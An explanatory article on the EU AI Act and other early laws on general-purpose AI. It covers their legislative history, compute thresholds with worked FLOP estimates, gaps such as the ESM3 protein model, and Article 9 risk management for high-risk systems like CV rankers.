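# The EU AI Act and other early laws and policies on general-purpose AI risk

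## How governments came to regulate the risks of general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI developed and used to power its chatbot ChatGPT, was the usual example in the years when the first laws took shape. It could draft a contract, write software or explain a diagnosis, and other companies could build it into their own products.

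Since 2023, governments have begun to require, or at least recommend, that developers of the most capable AI models assess what harm those models could do and act on the findings. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and places duties on the developers themselves. California and New York have passed narrower statutes. China, South Korea and Japan also have laws, with rather different aims. Much of the rest is unenforceable guidance or political commitments.

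Much of the vocabulary comes from EU law. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a model as general-purpose if it shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of "downstream systems or applications". The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping until they reach the market. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

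The Act also separates the model from the AI system that a customer uses. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4 was the model inside it. A model can reach the market without a system around it. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, lists software libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies as ways this can happen. The hardest dispute in the making of the Act was over whether it should regulate models or systems.

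### Why product-safety law fits these models badly

European product-safety law regulates products according to their intended purpose. The maker of a toy or a medical device declares its purpose, shows that it meets the requirements for that purpose, and then sells it. For some products, an outside body must do the checking. The European Commission, the EU's executive, followed this pattern when it drafted the AI Act. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 proposal explains that a system counts as high-risk because of its intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". The Act therefore places strict duties on software that sorts job applicants' CVs, an example from the Commission's *AI Act* overview, but almost none on a spam filter, even if the two work in much the same way.

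The law also defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This gives the provider of a CV sorter a manageable job, because it knows who will use the software and on whom, and can check whether the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

The provider of a general-purpose model has no specific purpose to start from. It could declare that the model is for "working with text", but that is too vague for an assessor to test. Or it could declare that the model is not for hiring or medicine, and might then avoid the strict duties altogether under a law based only on purpose. A firm that later builds a hiring tool on the model knows the purpose, but it did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect or retrain the model. In its 2023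 amendments to the proposed AI Act, the European Parliament cited the downstream firm's lack of control over the model's development and the resulting imbalance of power.

Some harms also aren't tied to a particular product. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can try a chatbot that its provider advertises for homework. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for harms on the largest scale. The term covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. These risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, in the edition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes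 as examples. It treats the risk as growing with a model's capabilities and reach, which are separate from its intended purpose.

### Risk, risk assessment and risk management

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. For example, a failure that has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a year and would cost €100,000 has an expected cost of €10,000 a year, as does one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost €10 million. The Act's definition does not require multiplication, though, and many people would consider the rare, large loss worse, especially if it were irreversible. For AI models, the probability estimate is usually less reliable than the severity estimate because there is no long record of accidents to count, and two careful assessors can reach very different estimates.

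Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong, analysing how likely and how severe it is, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. Risk management includes assessment and whatever the developer does to reduce the risk, monitor it after release and document it. For example, if a model might help a beginner write malicious software, the developer assesses the risk by measuring how much help the model gives and deciding whether that much is tolerable. Managing the risk also includes training the model to refuse such requests and watching accounts for abuse.

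Article 3 defines neither term, and people who write about AI policy often use them interchangeably. The distinction matters when reading a statute, because a legislature can require a company to assess a risk and publish the result without requiring it to reduce the risk to any particular level.

### Binding law, voluntary guidance and codes

A binding law creates a duty and gives somebody the power to enforce it. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes voluntary guidance, which describes methods that companies are free to ignore. The Commission also has a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, which invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations and is meant to ease the transition to the new rules.

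Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law. The AI Act states those duties in general terms, and the Code sets out a procedure for meeting them. Under the Code, a company identifies systemic risks, assesses them, determines whether they are acceptable and puts mitigations in place (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). A provider that follows the Code can cite it as evidence that it complies with the Act, while one that declines to sign has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. Technical standards have long played a similar role in EU product law, where a product that follows the official standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements.

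### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position on the proposal. The three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted uses of AI into unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. The high-risk class covered safety components of products that already needed outside checks, plus stand-alone uses on a list that the Commission could extend within fixed areas. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission argued that this design was proportionate because the law would burden companies only where a system was likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights.

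The Council's negotiating position, announced on 6 December 2022, added provisions for AI systems that can serve many purposes and that another company might integrate into a high-risk product (Council of the EU, 2022, *General Approach on AI Act*). OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have been the reason. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Council left the details to an implementing act, a detailed rule adopted after the law itself, which would follow a consultation and an impact assessment.

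ChatGPT then became very popular, and the question became central to the negotiation. Parliament wanted the law itself to impose duties on "foundation models", then the term for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Two of its committees backed this in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, which mentions GPT by name. The full Parliament followed on 14 June. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that developers would have to register their models in an EU database before release, and to assess and reduce the risks those models posed to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The amendments did not class foundation models as high-risk. Parliament also acknowledged in them that expertise in checking such models was lacking and that methods for outside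 audits were still being developed, so the amendments relied heavily on developers' own testing, with independent evaluators as one possible addition.

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, sought a tiered compromise that would impose stricter duties only on "high-impact" models. The talks stalled on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy would not accept this compromise. Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

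They mainly argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology, so a risk-based law should regulate general-purpose systems but not the models. They objected to writing untested norms into law, wanted European companies to be able to compete globally, and pointed out that the EU already had laws on data protection and online platforms. Instead of legal duties, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document with information such as the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the intended use, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. Sanctions could be introduced only after an observation period and a further impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly left breaches uncorrected.

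Industry groups made a similar argument. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, led 15 associations in a joint statement asking negotiators to regulate high-risk applications and not "the underlying technology as such". They argued that both Parliament and the Council had already strayed from the original risk-based design.

A Parliament official reacted by telling Euractiv (2023), "This is a declaration of war." A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of the two co-rapporteurs steering the bill for Parliament, had said that negotiators could perhaps break the deadlock by leaving foundation models to implementing acts, which was roughly what the Council had wanted in 2022. But he said delegating was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euronews (2023) reported that experts had signed an open letter to the three countries'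 leaders, asking governments to regulate AI instead of letting companies regulate themselves.

The critics' substantive case was mostly about who is able to fix which problems. An expert brief published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argued that risks originating in a model spread to many applications, where nobody can effectively mitigate them. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), added that the joint paper would shift compliance and liability costs from a few large developers to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. Bareis also blamed pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the French and German developers of such models. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) disputed the claim that no other product is regulated at the level of the model, noting that companies such as OpenAI charge for access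 to their models, which on this view makes the models themselves products.

Both camps said they were protecting European business, but they had different businesses in mind. The critics overstated their case in places. The Future of Life Institute wrote of exempting foundation models "from regulation entirely", and Bareis of a scheme with no external check and no sanctions, although the joint paper allowed for some external checks and some sanctions. The paper's main weakness seems to be that it didn't oblige developers to judge whether a risk was acceptable, or to reduce it. A model card would have reported only what the developer found. The three governments' complaint about untested norms was fair, and Parliament partly conceded it in its own amendments.

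The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May. The final Act puts duties on models in two tiers, the structure that France, Germany and Italy had rejected. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk, a class that depends partly on the amount of computation used in training, must also evaluate and adversarially test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* settles the old argument by stating that these duties apply whether the provider supplies the model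 on its own or inside a system or product.

The three governments got some of what they wanted. The final scheme includes documentation for every model and a code based on industry practice, though a legal duty now backs the code. The Act also kept its rules for high-risk uses alongside the new ones, but a 2026 amendment has since postponed the high-risk rules.

### The main measures, 2023 to December 2026

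Other governments also acted in the same months. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models. Two days later, Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The table uses the year of adoption, which for several laws is well before their duties begin.

| Year | Measure | Binding? | Whom it addresses | In force in December 2026? |
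|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | Yes | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Yes, since August 2023 |
| 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | No | Developers of advanced AI systems | No legal force |
| 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models | No; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
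| 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Signatory governments | No legal force |
| 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No | Companies that signed | No legal force |
| 2024 | NIST's Generative AI Profile | No | Organisations that develop or use generative AI | No legal force |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | Yes | Providers of general-purpose models; providers and deployers (professional users) of AI systems | Yes; model duties since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
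| 2024 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it | Yes, since January 2026 |
| 2025 | Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes, but without penalties for companies | Mainly the government; companies have a duty to cooperate | Yes, since 2025 |
| 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No, but it helps to prove compliance with the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that sign | In use since August 2025 |
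| 2025 | California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time | Yes, since January 2026 |
| 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large developers of frontier models | Not yet; it takes effect in January 2027 |
| 2026 | EU amendment to the AI Act (Digital Omnibus) | Yes | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems | Yes, since July 2026 |

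## Which models the rules cover

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all start with training compute when identifying the models that need the closest attention. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the other three use 10^26. Each law also adds its own conditions, which matter about as much as the tenfold difference in thresholds.

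### Estimating training compute

Developers of language models usually estimate compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

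For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the higher threshold of 10^26. A model of that size would need about 83 trillion training tokens to cross the higher threshold.

Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The formula then includes only these active parameters. If 20 of the 200 billion parameters are active, the total falls to 1.8 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, also complicates the calculation. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes six, so the total depends on how many attempts the developer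 generates and then throws away.

A developer can also estimate the computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models accept either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

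### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. The definition in Article 3(63) sets no numerical threshold, but Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Self-supervision means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts.

The guidelines added a more practical test. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page summarizes it as covering models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language. The guidelines themselves also include models that generate images or video from text. The test is only indicative, though. A model that can do little besides write song lyrics is not covered, and neither are chess programs or weather models, however much compute they used.

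Some general-purpose models fall into a further category, those with systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The category therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, and a model that belongs in it today may not in five years. The European Commission says the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

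The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the text as amended to July 2026, gives two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is that technical tools and benchmarks show it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

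Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Since a developer plans its compute use in advance, it will often know before training begins. The provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A developer might say that it used its compute on an inefficient experiment and got a mediocre model. The provider must substantiate its argument, and the Commission can reject it.

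If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate it. When the Commission designates a model on its own judgement, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

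The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations falls under the systemic-risk rules, unless its provider successfully argues otherwise. A model below that threshold can still be covered. The Commission must adjust the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The July 2026 text still used the original threshold.

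### Modified, distilled and open models

Thousands of companies fine-tune existing models, meaning they train them further on their own data. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Without this threshold, every company that fine-tuned a model would take on a provider's duties for a model that somebody else built.

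For the 200-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model cannot determine or estimate its original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. The Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that few modifications might currently meet the threshold.

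This threshold is proportionate for a hospital that teaches a model its own terminology. It works less well for safety, because a brief fine-tune far below the threshold can remove a model's trained refusals. The original provider keeps its duties but has little control over copies that others have downloaded.

The rules treat smaller versions more strictly. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and quantisation means storing a model's parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Both can cost very little. The law-firm blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the original model's compute still counts, so a compact version of a covered model remains general-purpose. This rule is easy to apply when one company makes both versions, but a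 company that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute to add for the original.

A provider that publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation for the AI Office or for downstream companies, but it keeps its copyright and training-data duties. The guidelines define "free and open-source" narrowly. They exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, licences that require larger companies to buy separate permission, and models that the provider monetises. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing a model's parameters makes the model easier for outsiders to study, but it also means the provider can no longer withdraw the model.

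### The lines at 10^26

Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure in 2023, when probably no released model had reached it. The order required reports on models above that figure, and on models above 10^23 if their training used mainly biological sequence data. Both figures were to apply until the Commerce Department issued a technical definition. The order had no cost or revenue test.

California wrote the same threshold into a statute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together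 with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore train one of the world's largest models and have only the lighter duties.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the law close to California's and replaced the cost test with the revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws.

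South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds two conditions: the system must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of widespread and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The safety duties have no revenue test, but revenue helps determine whether a foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea.

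| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23, indicative | Generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU: systemic risk | 10^25, a rebuttable presumption | Commission can add general-purpose models below the line |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None |
| California | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
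| New York (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for large developers |
| South Korea | 10^26 | Most advanced technology; widespread and serious risk |

### Why legislators chose compute

California's statute requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider what makes a threshold workable: whether developers can tell before training or release if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

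Developers can roughly estimate a model's training compute in advance because they have to book the chips before they start. The calculation takes only a few lines, and an outsider who knows the size of the data centre and the length of the training run can at least check that the claimed figure is plausible. A benchmark score, by comparison, isn't available until the model has been trained, and people can disagree about what it means. A compute threshold also leaves out small companies and most academics, who can't afford enough compute to cross it by accident.

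But legislators care about compute only because it used to track capability, and growing evidence suggests that it now does so less closely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In many cases the total was considerably lower, according to a passage that a LessWrong user quotes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

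BackslashN reports a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the number includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A figure for initial training alone would have left out a large and growing part of the work. A commenter in the same discussion, guessing from outside the company, thinks the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, which would be consistent with the word "most".

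The consequences differ a good deal from law to law:

- **EU.** A Claude model at, say, 4 × 10^25 is well above the line. Even one below 10^25 would belong to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, because the capability condition stands on its own.
- **California.** A model below 10^26 is not a frontier model, however capable it is. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the line, it remains a frontier developer and its company-wide duties continue, but duties tied to the release of a frontier model would not reach the rest of its range. A rival that never crossed the line would escape the law altogether.
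- **New York.** The same gap will open in January 2027, as the law uses the same number.
- **South Korea.** The compute line is a necessary condition, so a model below it is outside the safety duties even if its risks are severe.

Executive Order 14110 would have missed these models as well, had it survived.

The compute count could still differ under each law. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, and the guidelines add the original model's compute when a provider distils it. If a Claude model learned from the outputs of a larger unreleased model, its EU total could be well above the compute used in its own training. California's definition covers later changes to a "preceding foundation model" but does not mention distillation, so a developer could plausibly leave the larger model out of its California count.

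### How models get better without more training compute

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold get stronger every year. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than before. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a measure based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which shows a 40% acceleration from October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the spread of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

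Epoch AI's finding is about speed and doesn't by itself show that compute has stopped mattering. Developers were also buying far more chips in those years. Anthropic's disclosure is more direct evidence because it puts an upper limit on the compute used for models that were at or near the frontier. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, which a count of one model's training compute excludes.

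Another gap is that no statute counts the computation a model uses at run time. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and it generally does better on hard problems when it takes more of them. Each generated token takes about two operations per active parameter. For a 200-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, and a million tokens of reasoning take about 4 × 10^17. The longer run may give the customer much better results, but it doesn't add to the model's training total.

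Compute can still be useful as a first filter, but its limits suggest that the EU was wise to treat its threshold as a presumption and add a second way for models to qualify. They also suggest that California took more of a risk by making its threshold the whole definition. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover many of the models it now misses, but the same process would then cause the new threshold to start missing models too.

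### A protein model outside the lines

Narrow models cause a different problem because they can be dangerous in one field without being very large. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. The user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords about its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the larger versions, which have 7 and 98 billion parameters, only through an online service with safety filters.

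In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers the downloadable version of ESM3. They compared the model's abilities with a seven-step chain from the intention to carry out a biological attack to the release of the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings come from the model's documentation, not from experiments, and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

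Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate the protein model ESM3. Parts of the Act seem to support covering a model like this. ESM3 exceeds the billion parameters in Recital 98, Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development, and Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. But the systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, and the guidelines tie that status to language. ESM3 neither reads nor writes human language. The guidelines also exclude models built specifically to simulate physical systems, a description that nearly fits ESM3.

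The paper mistakenly gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version, about ten times the guidelines' threshold of 10^23. Its own parameter and token counts give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens). The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The smallest version, which is the downloadable one, therefore seems to fail the compute test as well as the language test. Executive Order 14110's separate threshold for biological models would probably have covered the large version, which is behind filters, and missed the small one.

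The paper proposes four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act.
- It could drop or loosen the language test in the guidelines, which it can do alone because they are not binding.
- Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

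The paper describes designation as the easiest step in the short term, but it may be harder than that suggests. The Commission would have to find ESM3's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it isn't obvious how to compare a protein generator with a chatbot. Loosening the language test would still not cover the small version if the 10^23 compute threshold stayed. The amendment would address the actual problem, but it would be slow, and someone would then have to define which narrow models are dangerous enough to be covered.

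### Other ways to draw the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics and policy experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, compared thresholds based on the developer, on cost and compute, and on a model's measured risks and effects. It favoured combining compute with other measures over using compute alone.

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. A law could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help with a cyberattack, however much compute its training used. This would include efficient models and, with suitable tests, narrow ones. The EU's capability condition already allows this approach, and the US government has a classified test for covered frontier models. But the results come only after the developer has trained the model and perhaps started using it internally. A low score can also mean that the testers didn't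 try hard enough, and developers have a reason not to try hard if a high score brings new duties. Regulators can still use training compute to decide which models to test first.

A newer proposal uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His plan was meant to slow development, but a law could in principle also use perplexity to define which models it covers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better guide than compute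 alone because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips.

Pachocki conceded that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and do not translate into specific dangers, that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and that it ignores progress after the initial training. This last weakness is serious for a legal threshold. Kaplan points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a limit would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the number. Their example is a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it is.

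A law can also cover the developer instead of the model. California's revenue test does this in part, and a legislature could go further and cover every company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. Such a company could not avoid the law by training more efficiently, and the law would cover models it uses only internally. Auditors also already check revenue and spending. But a spending test would miss a small company with a dangerous specialised model, and could burden a large company whose models are harmless.

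California may be moving towards broader coverage. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, which, taken literally, would apply whether or not a company's models exceed the 10^26 threshold. It also includes a recommendation for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That power would depend on what a company does with its models, so it could apply to models of any size.

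## Risk assessment for particular uses of AI

The older half of the EU AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use and does not use compute thresholds. Colorado's 2024 AI Act follows the same principle, and South Korea's law has a comparable class of "high-impact" AI.

### Four levels of risk

A single recruitment software company could have products at all four of the Act's risk levels. If one of them claimed to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, the company probably could not sell it in the EU, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without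 their consent.

The EU AI Act classes software that ranks CVs as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which also includes exam scoring, credit scoring and border control. The entry on recruitment, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, these systems are high-risk because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. A system can also be high-risk because of existing product law. For example, AI that serves as a safety component of a surgical robot is high-risk if that law requires an outside check of the robot.

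Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk class if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as putting applications in order of arrival, and do not profile people. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a part on preventing circumvention of this exemption.

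A tool that ranks CVs is unlikely to qualify for the exemption. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission rules out the exemption for a job-matching tool because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the draft guidelines, having a person approve the ranking doesn't by itself change the classification.

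The company's third product, a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, is subject only to transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Companies that publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made or altered them. A tool that finds a free interview slot would be at the lowest risk level, where the Act adds almost no requirements.

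### Article 9, step by step

Suppose a software company builds its CV ranker on a general-purpose model that it rents from another firm. The software company is the provider of the high-risk system, so Article 9 applies to it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires a documented process with four steps, which the provider repeats throughout the system's life:

1. The provider identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The model may have learned from old text that engineers are men. The tool may also mark down gaps in employment, which would hurt people who took parental leave.
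2. It estimates how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A busy recruiter might reject everyone below tenth place without opening a CV, or use a tool designed for warehouse jobs to choose managers.
3. After release, it evaluates other risks that appear in data from customers. These data might show that the tool ranks people with foreign degrees too low, which nobody had thought to test.
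4. It adopts measures against the risks.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. For instance, it could remove names and dates of birth from CVs before the model reads them. It then adds controls for risks it cannot eliminate, perhaps by making recruiters open a CV before they can reject it. Finally, it gives customers information and, where appropriate, training.

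The law is best read as requiring the provider to address misuse like the busy recruiter's. The fourth step oddly mentions only the risks identified in the first, which leave out misuse, but a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks it evaluated under all the steps.

Under Article 9, the provider has done enough when the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not define an acceptable level of risk or specify who decides. In practice, the provider decides first, and an authority may later disagree.

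Article 9 also requires providers to test their tools before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. A provider that chose these after testing might try several measures of fairness and report the one its tool passed.

For the CV ranker, the provider might decide that it must be 95% confident that the tool's shortlisting rates for qualified men and women differ by less than 5 percentage points. It tests the tool on 1,000 of each, and the tool shortlists 61% of the men and 58% of the women. The measured gap is 3 points, but the margin of error is about 4 points, so the true gap could be 7 and the tool fails. With 10,000 of each and the same rates, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points and the tool passes. The 5-point limit is invented for this example. The Act requires only that thresholds be appropriate to the system's purpose.

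A similar test for ethnicity or disability needs data that EU privacy law normally protects. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards.

### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that for most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process matches that documentation.

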